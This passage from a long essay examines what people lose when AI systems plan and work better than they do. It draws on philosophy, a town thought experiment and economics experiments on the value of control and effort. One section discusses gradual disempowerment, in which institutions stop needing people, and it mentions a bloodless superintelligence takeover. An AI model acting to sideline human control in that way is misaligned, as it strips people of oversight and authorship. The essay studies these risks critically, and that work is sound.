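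Suppose that 20,001 residents vote on the dairy, and that as far as any one resident can tell, each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. Her vote will then decide the outcome about once in 180 votes. If each of the others instead has a 51% chance of preferring the flats, her vote will decide the outcome about once in 10,000 votes, or once in roughly 10,000 years at one vote a year. She has therefore lost almost no individual control over the town.

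Together, the residents had a great deal of control, since the result would have changed if they had all changed sides. Each resident had a share in that control, but sharing in what a group does is different from having power over it. Many complaints that seem to be about control may be about losing a part in a common project.

Even collective control over history is easy to exaggerate. In a 2026 essay, the economist Jakub Growiec describes civilisation as developing without central control. People pursue their own aims with limited knowledge, and the result may be something nobody wanted. He points out that nearly everyone is cautious, yet humanity ends up testing every dangerous technology it invents.

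This helps the defenders of the AI system more than Growiec might like. The residents had probably wanted affordable rents for decades and failed to get them. Once they could set a target and have the system meet it, their wishes had more effect on rents than ever before. They gave up control over how to reach the target, but someone who cares mainly about rents may think that she now directs more of her town's history.

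### Starting things together

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt distinguishes labour, which meets the body's recurring needs, from work, which produces lasting things, and both from action, in which people begin something new among others who may respond in ways they can't foresee. She would not have called setting a target political action. She thought that philosophers since Plato had tried to escape the uncertainty of action by treating politics as a kind of making, in which one person has the plan, the others carry it out, and nothing unexpected happens. A planning system that never failed would remove that uncertainty entirely.

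Gervet quotes Arendt's warning that the modern age may end in "the deadliest, most sterile passivity history has ever known". Her immediate target was theories that treat what people do as predictable behaviour. She feared that these theories might come true in a society of dutiful job-holders, so she was not predicting that machines would outdo people at politics.

Her views also create a difficulty for the dissenters. At a conference on her work in 1972, she said that whether people should have decent housing is a matter for administration, not politics. She thought that whether the housing should be racially integrated was a political question. By that standard, the system could take over most of the town's planning without threatening what she valued, as long as people kept arguing about questions such as integration.

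A beginning still seems to count even if the system predicted it. When a couple marry, their friends may have expected it for years, but the marriage still begins with the couple. It would do more damage if the system always finished what people started. A system that gives people what they want quickly enough can prevent a common project without refusing anyone anything. Suppose a resident decides to campaign for the reopening of the old canal. She writes a leaflet on Monday, and by Thursday the system has filled the canal with water. She gets the canal without having to persuade the anglers or fall out with the treasurer.

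Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes something similar in an office, where an engineer dreads hearing his colleagues ask why he doesn't just give a problem to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A discussion that might once have lasted well over an hour now ends in minutes with an impressive solution. He is fine with having the solution but minds that the others no longer treat him as an authority. This is one man's account, and part of what he has lost is rank. A junior colleague might not regret that, but has also lost the hour of discussion.

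Shared projects may also be what makes a group a "we". Miller, a political philosopher, describes self-determination as a people's ability to decide on its own laws and policies, free from outside domination, and asks what makes a set of individuals a people. He argues that theorists inspired by Kant can't answer this without tacitly relying on the political identities they reject. If such identities come partly from deciding things together, the residents of a town that has decided nothing for fifty years may no longer form a group that could object.

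### What everyone is aiming at

The philosopher Santiago Mejia thinks that most writing on meaningful work looks at one worker at a time and so misses how much each worker's aims depend on everybody else's. He calls paid work a central organising end of modern Western societies. People prepare for it in childhood and retire from it in old age, and it separates weekdays from weekends. Students and stay-at-home parents also live partly by its standards.

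Mejia's main comparison is with the Crow, a nomadic people of the American plains whose life centred on hunting buffalo and fighting neighbouring tribes. Once the buffalo had gone and the Crow had moved to a reservation, a young man could not be brave in the sense his people had always meant. He had no enemy to face and no ceremony to honour him. The chief Plenty Coups said that after the buffalo went away "nothing happened". Mejia takes from the philosopher Jonathan Lear the idea that the Crow had lost both these activities and the concepts by which they understood a good life.

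Dora has lost her timetables, but she can still think of herself as someone who was good at her job, because her neighbours understand what that means. Mejia fears a greater loss, a time when the idea of being good at a job no longer makes sense to anyone. He rejects Susskind's suggestion that work matters because people spend so many hours at it, since we would then also have to write about meaningful sleep. Susskind could reasonably answer that he meant waking hours.

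A serious weakness of the comparison is that the Crow lost nearly everything at once. They were poor, the government had banned their way of life, and settlers had taken over the plains. We can't tell how they would have fared if they had lost the buffalo but stayed rich and in charge of their own affairs. Plenty Coups also spent the rest of his long life finding new goals for his people, including schooling. Mejia himself allows that a culture's ideals are open to criticism, and one could think that a society organised around paid work deserves a better ideal.

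If Mejia is right, a society needs a shared end, and it could have one without directing its history. Medieval villagers believed that God, rather than they or their king, decided where history was going. They still had a shared idea of a good life and a part to play in a story whose outline they knew. Most historians would hesitate to say that the villagers' lives lacked meaning.

### Minor characters

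The villagers thought that every soul mattered to the story's author. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky considers a future in which people are well looked after but matter much less to events. His example is the Culture, a rich and peaceful civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels. Vast artificial Minds run it, and its human citizens can do more or less as they please. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds have replaced the humans as the main characters of their own civilisation. He would prefer a powerful AI that is not a person, so that it would be more like a force of nature than like a neighbour who is better than you at everything.

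That proposal would remove the rival, but it would not by itself give people anything important to do, since a machine that isn't conscious could still make all the decisions. And most people have always been minor characters in the history of their times. A baker in Lyon in 1805 had very little influence on Napoleon's Europe, though he presumably mattered a great deal in his own street. Yudkowsky's complaint must be that the whole species would now be in the baker's position, with no human directing events as Napoleon did, and it's not clear that the baker should mind that.

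Lederman also fears that people might be unable to follow the great projects of the day. The baker could at least read about Austerlitz and have an opinion. Life & Letters (2026), a University of Texas magazine, quotes Bill Gates asking what purpose humans would have if the world had solved problems such as hunger and disease. The projects left for machines after that might be beyond any human's understanding, though people would still benefit from them.

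Danaher's argument suggests that understanding matters for control, but it may also matter for its own sake. A mason who worked on a cathedral for thirty years and died before it was finished knew what he was helping to build. If he had cut the same stones for a purpose nobody could explain to him, he would have earned the same wages but had less reason to be proud.

An AI system could help people understand a project by explaining it as well as anyone can. If the project were hard enough, the explanation would still lose something, as already happens when physicists describe black holes to the public in pictures that are not quite right. People are glad to have those pictures anyway. But even a very good explanation would not answer the dissenters' complaint about authorship, because the people listening may still be only an audience.

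### Institutions that stop needing people

The residents' position has so far been secure because they could end the arrangement at any election. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how a society might lose such powers without anybody taking them away, a process they call gradual disempowerment.

In their account, states and companies serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs staff and customers. As AI systems become cheaper and better in each of these roles, competition pushes institutions to use them. The institutions then have less reason to care what people want. These changes also reinforce each other, because companies that no longer need workers can lobby a government that no longer needs those workers' taxes.

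If taxes on people's wages and spending bring in 60% of a government's revenue, a general strike will force it to negotiate within weeks. If that share has fallen to 3% because machines now generate most of the income, the government can wait until the strikers give up. This can happen without anyone repealing the right to strike or wishing the strikers harm.

This argument depends on several premises. One is that machines could do nearly all the work, which any discussion of a world run by AI already grants. A more doubtful one is that institutions respond to people mainly because they need them. Governments that live on oil revenue have a reputation for ignoring their citizens, but Norway was already a strong democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is one. Pensioners and disabled people, whose work few institutions need, do fairly well in many countries, although they have relatives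 and votes. Laws and habits can evidently keep an institution responsive for decades after the need has gone. It is much harder to say whether they could do so indefinitely with no human officials left to feel ashamed.

Competition may also be weaker than the argument requires. Suppose two countries start equally rich, and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by only 2% because it keeps people in charge. After fifty years, the slower country is about 61% as rich as the faster one, but 2.7 times as rich as it was at the start. It could live with that gap, though it might not dare to if it had an aggressive neighbour.

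Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although he argues that people usually notice what is happening to them and organise. He cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to a door that people must still decide to walk through. He also thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause sudden social upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a sound bank.

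This is a fair criticism of any forecast that leaves politics out. But the premise about need also applies to the opposition. Most movements that won concessions in the past could refuse to work, fight or pay. If AI systems make those refusals harmless, protest works best early on. Jedlička's historical examples come from times when rulers needed the protesters. He claims only that conflict would open up more possible futures, not that it would turn out well.

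### When every town has the same bridge

Mishra's *Obsolescence without hostility* (*AI & Society*, 2026) proposes a different mechanism, whose result he calls "extinction by success". He argues that necessity has always tied people to one another. Scarcity forced them to take part in society, which gave them roles that brought recognition and purpose. If AI systems come to outperform people at production, coordination, government and creative problem-solving, and no longer require them, human action stops being "causally load-bearing".

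He thinks the main cause would be uniformity. Optimisers select whatever works best, so solutions converge without anyone imposing them, and the differences between people no longer affect the outcome.

Suppose, for example, that every bridge design gets a score from 0 to 100, and people's proposals are spread evenly over that range. When the best existing design scores 50, half of all new proposals will improve on it. When it scores 90, one in ten will, and when it scores 99, one in a hundred. Once a machine has found a design that scores 100 and every town has built it, people can keep proposing designs, but no bridge will change as a result.

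The example works because the criteria for scoring designs never change. If the residents of one town decide that they care more about the view from the bridge than about its cost, a different design may score highest, and their participation will have changed the outcome. People can also use the same methods for very different ends. Airliners have converged on much the same shape because engineers everywhere face the same air, but they still take passengers to different places. Mishra's conclusion would follow more easily if people's ends converged as well. Value capture might cause that, but competition between designs doesn't.

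Uniformity also seems to matter less than Mishra supposes. An AI system might study each town's history and light and design a different, beautiful bridge for it, but the residents would have no more part in the design than if every bridge were identical. They become irrelevant when the system can do the work without them, whether or not its designs vary.

Mishra rejects the reply that people could simply give their own lives meaning, because he thinks meaning requires outcomes that are really open and depend on what people do. Even if he is right, Nina could still ask someone to marry her. The answer would be open and would depend on the two of them, and a superior planner would not make their decision redundant unless it interfered. So his argument applies much better to collective outcomes, such as bridges and budgets, than to private life. The historical premise is also weaker than it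 looks. Meaning has always accompanied necessity, but it has also always accompanied minor illness, and we can't infer that it depends on either. Mishra rightly presents the argument as conditional and concerned with the long run.

### Does humanity want to be in charge?

Growiec believes that people have good reason to resist such a future. He uses Yudkowsky's idea of humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what we would all want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished to be. He argues that a future with a superintelligence is good only if the superintelligence pursues this volition for us. But he suspects, though he admits he can't prove it, that the volition includes a refusal to give up control. If he is right, even a bloodless takeover that brought prosperity could be a dystopia, and a superintelligence that did what we wanted would have to be designed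 not to take control.

He argues for this by claiming that people in general try to maximise control, by surviving, gathering resources, using them efficiently and finding new ways to do all three. He describes these as instrumental goals, meaning that they serve almost any other goal a person might have. But if we want control only as a means to ends such as health and safety, we lose nothing when a reliable machine supplies them. To show that we should refuse such a machine, he has to show that we also want control for its own sake. Even if people want that kind of control over their daily lives, it doesn't follow that they want humanity to control the galaxy.

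Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, thinks that opposition to data centres, though expressed as worry about water and electricity, comes partly from a deeper fear that machines will make human beings unnecessary. The heads of AI companies answer by promising to cure cancer. In her view, they choose that promise because modern societies know how to value relief from physical suffering but have half forgotten how to talk about dignity and purpose. She says that a vague promise to cure disease is not worth having if it means permanently downgrading most people's existence.

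She is guessing at the protesters' motives, as she partly acknowledges, and some of those who live next to a data centre may just dislike the noise. But she is right that a cure for cancer doesn't address a fear of being useless.

The claim about what we should give up for purpose is harder to accept, for the same reason that a doctor shouldn't insist on making her own diagnoses when a machine would save more of her patients. Teslo opens with General John Stark's remark that death is not the worst of evils. Stark was entitled to say that about his own death, but not on behalf of the nearly ten million people cancer kills each year. Teslo doesn't claim that we have to choose between a cure and a purpose, and we may well not have to.

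### Goals, vetoes and reserved decisions

If the residents want both good results and some authorship, they could try to divide the work with the system. In the simplest division, the residents set the goals, including how much weight each of their values gets, and the system does everything else.

When residents set the goals and the system makes the plan, how much control they keep depends on how many choices their goals settle. Suppose that planning the dairy site involves ten yes-or-no choices, giving 1,024 possible plans. If the residents' goals rule out all but eight, they have in effect made seven of the choices and left three to the system. If only one plan meets their goals, they have in a sense made all ten. But they may not know what they have chosen, just as someone who asks a taxi driver for the cheapest hotel in Naples has specified one hotel without knowing what it is like.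 The plan is the residents' own only if they could roughly foresee it, so they would do better to set goals in stages and look at drafts.

Pettit has described the citizens of a democracy as editors as well as authors, because they can contest what a government does after they elect it. A veto would let people contest an AI's decisions in the same way. But if they could only reject decisions, they would have some influence on their history without being its authors.

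The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how much power a veto leaves to whoever makes the proposals. Suppose the residents would like 50 flats on the site, and will get 20 if they turn the proposal down. They will accept anything up to 80, because 80 is as far from 50 as 20 is. If turning it down means no flats at all, they will accept up to 100. A planner with its own agenda could therefore get much of what it wanted, and more as the alternative got worse. A system that serves the residents faithfully would propose 50, and their veto would be a safeguard in case it stopped doing so. But that safeguard weakens as people forget how to run the buses and the drains, because refusing the system's plans then does them more harm, until they have to accept whatever it proposes.

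A faithful system would also rarely provoke a veto, because it would predict what the residents would reject and avoid proposing it. An unused veto can still matter if it affects what the system proposes. The British monarch could in theory refuse assent to a bill, but none has since 1708, and nobody drafts a bill today with the king's refusal in mind, so that veto no longer affects legislation. The residents could test whether their own veto still works by occasionally rejecting a proposal and seeing what happens.

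They could also reserve some decisions entirely. Good candidates are decisions where a mistake would be tolerable, where the residents can understand what is at stake, and where better calculation would not produce a better answer, as may be true of the choice between flats and the old dairy. The choice of drugs in the hospital would be a poor candidate.

The danger is that the list will contain only trifles. Britain divided the powers of India's provinces in this way in 1919. Indian ministers who answered to elected councils took over subjects such as education and public health, while the governors kept the police and most of the money. The Indian National Congress condemned the scheme as inadequate, and ministers often couldn't pay for new schools. The subjects Indians received were important, but the British had drawn up the list and could change it. The residents would be in a stronger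 position if they wrote their own list and could lengthen it without asking the system. If they kept only the summer festival, in thirty years they would know how to run nothing else, so they would also need to reserve enough of the practical work to stay competent at it, including some that the system would do better.

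## Experiments on choosing, making and effort

If the residents keep some planning that the system would do better, they accept a slightly worse town so that it is partly their own work. Economists have tested on a small scale whether people will make this kind of trade. But someone who refuses to hand over a decision may simply expect to decide better, so an experiment has to rule out that motive before it bears on the dissenters' complaint.

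### The price of a decision

The economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found a way to do this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), an experiment with Swiss participants. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux repeated it in France and Japan in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2020). One participant, the principal, starts with the right to run a risky project and can pass that right to another, the agent. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions and decides how much effort to put in, which here means buying a chance of success. A 60% chance, for example, costs 36 points.

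In one of the ten games, a principal who runs her favoured version of the project with a 60% chance of success gets 184 points if it succeeds and 64 if it fails, an average of 136. If the agent runs the project, she spends no points on effort and gets 190 if it succeeds and 100 if it fails, so a 40% chance of success gives her the same average. She states the lowest chance of success at which she would let him take over, without knowing how much effort he has chosen. If she says 60%, she turns down any chance between 40% and 60%, even though it would earn her more on average than running the project herself.

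She might only dislike risk, or care about what the agent earns. To test this, the second half of the session shows her two lotteries. One has the payoffs and odds she faced by keeping control, and the other has those she would have faced by delegating at her stated minimum. Nobody tells her where the lotteries came from, and there is no longer a project to run. For each lottery, she names the smallest certain sum she would take instead. Her choice in the game implied that keeping control and delegating at that minimum were equally good to her. If she now values the delegation lottery at 20 points more than the control lottery, control itself was worth 20 points to her.

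The Swiss principals valued control at 27 points on average. Ferreira and colleagues analysed the choices of 274 principals and found averages of 19 to 42 points, depending on the country and the version of the game. About 89% of the principals valued the delegation lotteries more highly. The sums were small, since 100 points were worth €2.50 in France.

In one version, a computer program replaced the agent and chose its effort level at random. Principals still valued control at about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. Ferreira and colleagues found no sign that principals valued control more when another person might decide for them, or when they would be deciding for another person. They seemed to want to carry out their own decision, regardless of who or what would otherwise decide. This gives a little reason to think the residents would mind a machine at least as much as a foreign governor.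 But the program was no better than the principals at running projects, whereas the town's system is better than the residents at planning.

The measure could also reflect habits unrelated to control. Someone used to haggling might name a high minimum in the hope of a better offer, even though the agent never sees that figure. This is less likely in the version with the random program, because there is nobody to haggle with, but some people may still do it out of habit.

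### Betting on oneself

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) reports an experiment in which participants, most of them students at the University of Delaware, looked at logic questions for fifteen seconds each. They estimated their own chance of answering one question correctly and a partner's chance of answering another. Then they chose whether to receive $20 if they got their own question right or if their partner did. While choosing, they saw only their two estimates. Someone who gives herself a 50% chance and her partner a 55% chance should expect to earn $1 less on average if she bets on herself.

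If participants had cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of choices. They did so in 64.9%, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control. Overconfidence doesn't explain the gap, because the 56.4% was calculated as if people's opinions of themselves were correct.

Participants varied a good deal around the average. In a working paper with the same title, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) found that the most common premium was zero. Just over a quarter of participants paid for control and some paid to avoid it, so the town presumably has all three kinds of resident.

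Angst and Borowiecki (2013), in *Delegation and motivation*, had 130 people play a different game, in which a principal could pass a decision to an agent. Participants tended to see deciding as a burden, and the agents did not welcome it. It may matter that these agents were being given a decision, while the students at Delaware stood to lose one.

### Half a say

The premium can disappear if people give up only part of their control. Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024), in *Preference for Control vs. Random Dictatorship*, repeated the quiz experiment at Lancaster University with a shopping task, giving participants thirty seconds to find the cheapest of four baskets of fruit and vegetables. When 62 participants could rely on their own answer or a partner's, they chose their own about 66% of the time, although their own estimates justified doing so only 54% of the time. Another 60 participants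 could rely on their own answer or on a lottery equally likely to use either person's answer. They chose their own 52% of the time, which is about the share expected if they cared only about money.

This is odd if people value control by a fixed amount. Suppose a participant gives herself a 50% chance and her partner 60%. The lottery then wins 55% of the time, so insisting on her own answer lowers her chance of winning by 5 percentage points, compared with 10 when the alternative was her partner's answer. Even if the lottery takes away only half of her control, she should back herself at least as often as before. Estache and colleagues connect the result with other evidence that people sometimes like to leave a choice to chance. People may also mind being shut out more than they mind sharing control. In that case, the town could satisfy some of the dissenters by drawing lots between their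 design for a new square and the system's.

According to *Don't patronize me!*, an article on preferences for authorship, people are unwilling to use algorithms that predict far better than they do unless they can have some small effect on the prediction. It cites work by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who asked people to forecast students' test scores and offered them a statistical model to help. In one experiment, fewer than half the participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About seven in ten chose it when they could adjust the forecasts, and the share was similar whether they could change them by ten percentiles or by two.

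An adjustment of two percentiles can hardly correct a bad forecast, so most of these people can't have wanted it mainly for accuracy. A preference for authorship would explain their choice, but only if very little authorship can satisfy it. A cynical optimiser could conclude that letting the residents choose the colour of the benches would be enough to satisfy them.

People are often happy to take advice from algorithms. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that participants making numerical estimates gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice they believed came from other people. This fits the other findings, because people who take advice still give the final answer themselves.

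### Boxes, frogs and helicopters

In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) gave some of 52 American students a plain black storage box to assemble and gave the rest the same box ready-made. Each student then bid for their box. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at the price drawn. Students therefore had no reason to bid less than the box was worth to them, because a lower bid could lose them the box but could not reduce its price. The builders bid 78 cents on average and the others 48 cents.

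In the next experiment, students folded paper frogs and cranes and offered 23 cents for their own. Other people offered 5 cents for the same ones, and 27 cents for frogs and cranes made by experts. Norton and colleagues also asked 14 students who had folded cranes to guess what the average student would bid for the cranes. Their guess was 21 cents, slightly more than the 19 cents they had bid themselves.

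A third experiment tested whether the work alone was responsible. In pairs, 118 students received small Lego sets, such as a helicopter or a duck. Some received theirs ready-made, some built them, and some built them and then took them apart. The two students in each pair then bid against each other for both sets.

| What the student did | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received it ready-made | $0.32 | $0.26 |
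| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the students who had built their sets and left them standing bid significantly more for their own. Those who took theirs apart had handled the bricks for longer, so handling them can't explain the difference. In the last experiment, students who finished a storage box offered $1.46 for it. Those whom the experimenters stopped two steps early offered 59 cents, although they had all the pieces and could easily have finished it at home.

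In a later paper, *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, Mochon, Norton and Ariely trace the effect to feelings of competence. That would explain why finishing matters so much, since a half-built box gives people little evidence that they can build one.

These results are encouraging for Nina. The students valued the boxes they had made even though their work was not needed, since an identical box was available ready-made. But the groups were small, with only 39 people in the last experiment, and the bids varied so widely that the standard deviation for finished boxes was as large as the average. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

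### Sisyphus at Harvard

Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, studied what people will do for money when their work comes to nothing. They paid 40 male Harvard students to build identical 40-piece Lego figures, offering $2.00 for the first, $1.89 for the second and 11 cents less for each one after that. For half the students, the finished figures stayed on the desk. For the others, in what they called the Sisyphus condition, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next, then handed him back the same pieces.

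Students whose figures stayed on the desk built 10.6 on average, while those in the Sisyphus condition built 7.2. The typical student in the Sisyphus condition stopped when the pay for another figure was $1.40, compared with $1.01 in the other group. Skill also mattered less in the Sisyphus condition. The correlation between how fast students built and how many figures they made was 0.25, compared with 0.84 when the figures were kept. Practice makes people faster, which inflates both correlations, but the contrast remains when speed is measured only on each student's first figure.

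In a companion experiment, 104 MIT students searched sheets of random letters for pairs of the letter *s*, again for falling pay. One group wrote their names on the sheets, and the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it. These students completed about 9 sheets on average. A second group handed in unnamed sheets, which the experimenter put on a pile without looking, and completed 6.8. A third group watched the experimenter shred their work and completed 6.3, which was not significantly fewer than the second group.

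If Dora goes on writing timetables that no bus follows, she will be most like the students whose work was put on the pile. Nobody destroys what she makes, but nobody looks at it either, and in the experiment being ignored was almost as discouraging as having the work shredded. It might help a good deal if a neighbour read her timetables with interest, even if the buses still didn't follow them.

The Lego figures that stayed on the desk were no more useful than the ones the experimenter took apart. Ariely and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe leaving figures on the desk as putting "a thin veil over the futility of the task". So the students responded to how obvious the futility was. This weakens the experiment as evidence that people need real purposes, since it suggests that a fairly flimsy appearance of purpose will keep them working. The experiment was also short, and Nina would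 have her whole life to notice a futility that a student might miss in an hour.

### Effort before and after

These findings seem to conflict with people's tendency to avoid work. The psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola discuss this in *The Effort Paradox* (2018). People and other animals tend to choose the easier of two ways to the same reward. Yet they often value a thing more if they have worked for it, and they sometimes choose an activity, such as mountaineering, partly because it is hard.

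Some of the conflict is a matter of timing, because effort is a drawback when it lies ahead but can make the product seem more valuable once it is spent. The experimenters, not the students, decided who would build boxes. The builders valued their boxes at 30 cents more than the others did, but if they would have paid 40 cents to avoid assembling one, they would still have been right to take a ready-made box. The IKEA effect is therefore compatible with a world in which nearly everyone buys finished furniture.

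This affects how much weight to give the town's vote. Before the handover, residents would think of the evenings of planning meetings ahead and might overlook the pride they would later take in the result. Residents who had just finished planning a street might instead forget how tedious it was, so it isn't obvious which group to ask.

Timing doesn't explain why climbers seek out effort in advance. Inzlicht and his co-authors suggest that people may learn to like effort because it often comes before a reward. Georgia Clay and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (2022). They paid some participants according to how hard they tried at a mental task. Those participants later chose harder arithmetic problems than a comparison group, although the extra difficulty no longer earned them anything.

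### When an AI system does part of the work

In 2025, Suqing Wu and colleagues published four online experiments with about 3,500 participants in *Scientific Reports*. People did office tasks such as writing a performance review, with or without generative AI, and then moved on to a different task. The AI improved their work while they had it, but those who then worked alone did no better on the next task. When they switched to working alone, they felt more in control, but their intrinsic motivation (their interest in the task for its own sake) fell by about 11% on average and their boredom rose by about 20%.

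Motivation fell when people lost the system's help. The second task may have seemed dull because the first had been so easy. In a town where the system always helps, nobody would have to switch from assisted to unassisted work. The experiments are therefore better evidence about offices that use AI for only some tasks than about a world in which it does everything.

Studies of ownership address the dissenters' complaint more directly. For the 2025 preprint *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with neither. Nearly all of those who wrote unaided said the essay was fully theirs. ChatGPT users gave mixed answers, and most had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written. Each group had only 18 people, so the exact proportions mean little. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), Fiona Draxler and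 colleagues reported that people who had an AI system write a postcard for them often did not feel they owned the text but did not name the system as its author either, so people can claim authorship in public without feeling it.

Other experiments found that people liked working with AI. In a 2025 trial by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble spent a day developing product ideas. Those with AI reported more excitement and enthusiasm, and less anxiety and frustration, than those without it. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 453 professionals did writing tasks, and those who could use ChatGPT worked faster and were more satisfied with the work.

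These results don't contradict the studies of ownership, since someone can enjoy an afternoon's work and still feel that the product is only partly hers. The people in each case also kept a real share of the work, because they asked the system questions and decided what to hand in. The results don't show how the Procter & Gamble staff would have felt if the system had developed the product without them.

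### A bias or a value?

One can read most of these findings as mistakes. The students who folded paper cranes and guessed what others would bid named about four times what people had offered for other students' origami. The quiz-takers threw away money. Norton and colleagues note that rats and starlings also prefer food they have had to work for, presumably not because they value authorship. Psychologists have long explained the human preference by saying that people who have gone to trouble over something persuade themselves it was worth it. In 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills found that women who went through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group liked the group more than those who got in easily. On this reading, a well-informed resident would discount her attachment to the planning meetings, and an optimiser would be right to ignore it.

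Paying for control is not a mistake just because it costs money, any more than paying for a concert is. Owens and his co-authors distinguish losses that come from overconfidence, which are fairly clearly bad for the person, from losses that come from wanting control, which may not be. Their design separates the two by starting from each participant's beliefs about her own chances. Participants sometimes chose themselves even when they could see on the screen that their partner was the better bet.

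Owens and his co-authors had another 22 participants choose between the questions without estimating any probabilities, and these people bet on themselves more often than the others did. Some of the desire for control may therefore fade when people can see what it costs them, although the extra bets could also have come from overconfidence, which nobody had measured in that group. The 8% to 15% figure comes from the participants who had the odds in front of them when they chose.

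The students who made those guesses seem to have been wrong about other people's tastes, but that doesn't make their own tastes mistaken. A father can be wrong to think that strangers will enjoy his daughter's violin recital without being wrong to enjoy it himself. Explaining where a preference came from doesn't discredit it either, since people's love for their children also has causes, some of which they share with starlings.

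The dissenters can't use the experiments as proof either, for the same reason. If people's attachment to what they made isn't shown to be mistaken by its causes, it isn't shown to be justified by its existence. Effort might simply make people love whatever they have been doing, a little as the gods' injection did to Sisyphus. The Lego result is slight evidence against this. Building a helicopter and taking it apart again is quite like rolling a stone that comes back down, and it didn't make students significantly fonder of their own set. People seem to respond to having finished something, not merely to the effort. That is more sensible, but it doesn't follow that finishing a storage box matters.

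The stakes in these experiments are small, which makes it hard to generalise to more important decisions. In the quiz, someone who backs herself when her chances are ten percentage points worse loses $2 on average. A doctor who trusted her own judgement over a better machine's at the same disadvantage would lose one more patient in every ten, and the quiz doesn't show that she would do this, let alone that she should. Ferreira and colleagues found much the same preference for control when they doubled the payoffs, but only by a few euros. It is equally possible that people care much more about control when the decision is an important part of their lives. For example, someone might let a stranger answer a quiz question for her but refuse to let anyone choose her husband.

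The sessions were also short, under 40 minutes for the baskets of fruit and about two and a half hours for the delegation games, so nobody knows whether the students still liked their storage boxes a year later. Most of the participants were students who had grown up where effort was usually rewarded. If Clay and her colleagues are right that people can learn to value effort from being paid for it, Nina may never learn to. She might then take the ready-made box every time, and a repeat of these experiments with her generation could find no premium.

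## Observed cases of life without work and of activities machines have mastered

Nobody has lived in Nina's world, but many people have spent years without a job, and others have kept up an activity long after machines became better at it.

### Marienthal

Marienthal, a village near Vienna, depended on one textile factory, which closed at the start of the Great Depression. By 1932 three-quarters of the families had nobody in work. Researchers from Vienna visited about a hundred homes, ran medical consultations and classes partly to get to know people, and asked villagers to record how they spent their days.

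The villagers had far more free time than before and did less with it. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel (first published in 1933), reports that loans from the workers' library fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them and had recently acquired more books. Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper fell by 60% in three years, despite a cheap rate for the unemployed. Weeds took over the park that people used to be proud of.

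One man recorded that he spent his morning waking his boys, fetching wood and water, and going out to the field, and then "in the meantime midday comes around". Researchers watching the main street from a hidden window saw 46 of 68 men stop at least twice on their way along it, compared with only five of 32 women. The women had lost their wages too, but they still had households to run. Running a household did not replace the factory for all of them, and one woman said that she had worked harder at the factory but liked the life there.

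This bleak evidence may not apply to Nina, because these families lived on about a quarter of normal wages. Most of those who recorded their meals ate meat once a week or less, usually horse or rabbit, and one boy missed eight days of school because he had no shoes. Membership of the cremation society rose by 19%, apparently because it spared families the cost of a funeral. People this poor may stop reading because they are hungry or worried.

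The researchers judged that 70% of the families were resigned, 23% were unbroken and 7% had broken down. Forty years later, Lazarsfeld admitted that the team had never explained how it chose its samples and had worked out the categories by intuition. Sixty people had left the village, probably including some of the most energetic. One of the men who coped best had been head of the works council, and people still came to him for advice. His case suggests that being needed helped, though he may have coped well because he was the sort of man people ask for advice.

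### The work or the wages

To find out whether people miss work or only the money, a researcher has to separate the two. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) did this with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where refugees are barred from formal jobs. For eight weeks, one group worked about three days a week for $5.30 a week. A second group received the same amount for answering a weekly survey, and a third received $0.60 a week for answering it.

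According to Harvard Kennedy School's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, a summary of the experiment, workers noted four times a day what neighbours of their own sex were doing. The researchers told them this would help aid organisations improve their services. On an index of seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth, the workers ended 0.21 units above the group that received $0.60. Men who received only the larger payment became slightly more depressed, while women became less depressed with either that payment or the job.

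According to Hussam and colleagues, work improved mental health four times as much as the same amount of cash. After the eight weeks, about two-thirds of the workers were willing to work another week unpaid, and most of those would have turned down an easier activity to do so. The effect also seems large compared with those of other programmes. The World Bank's *Valuing work and the nonmonetary, psychosocial value of employment* puts it at 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for 44 weekly counselling sessions for mothers in the same camps.

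This is good evidence that these refugees gained something from work besides money, but it is less clear what. Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that the benefit came from meeting people or serving the community. The workers did come to feel more valuable to their families, although the cash group brought home just as much. If they felt this because their families respected people with jobs, the benefit might disappear in a society where nobody had one. The refugees also had very little else to do, whereas Nina could learn the cello. The experiment did not test whether an activity like that would have helped the refugees as much as work did.

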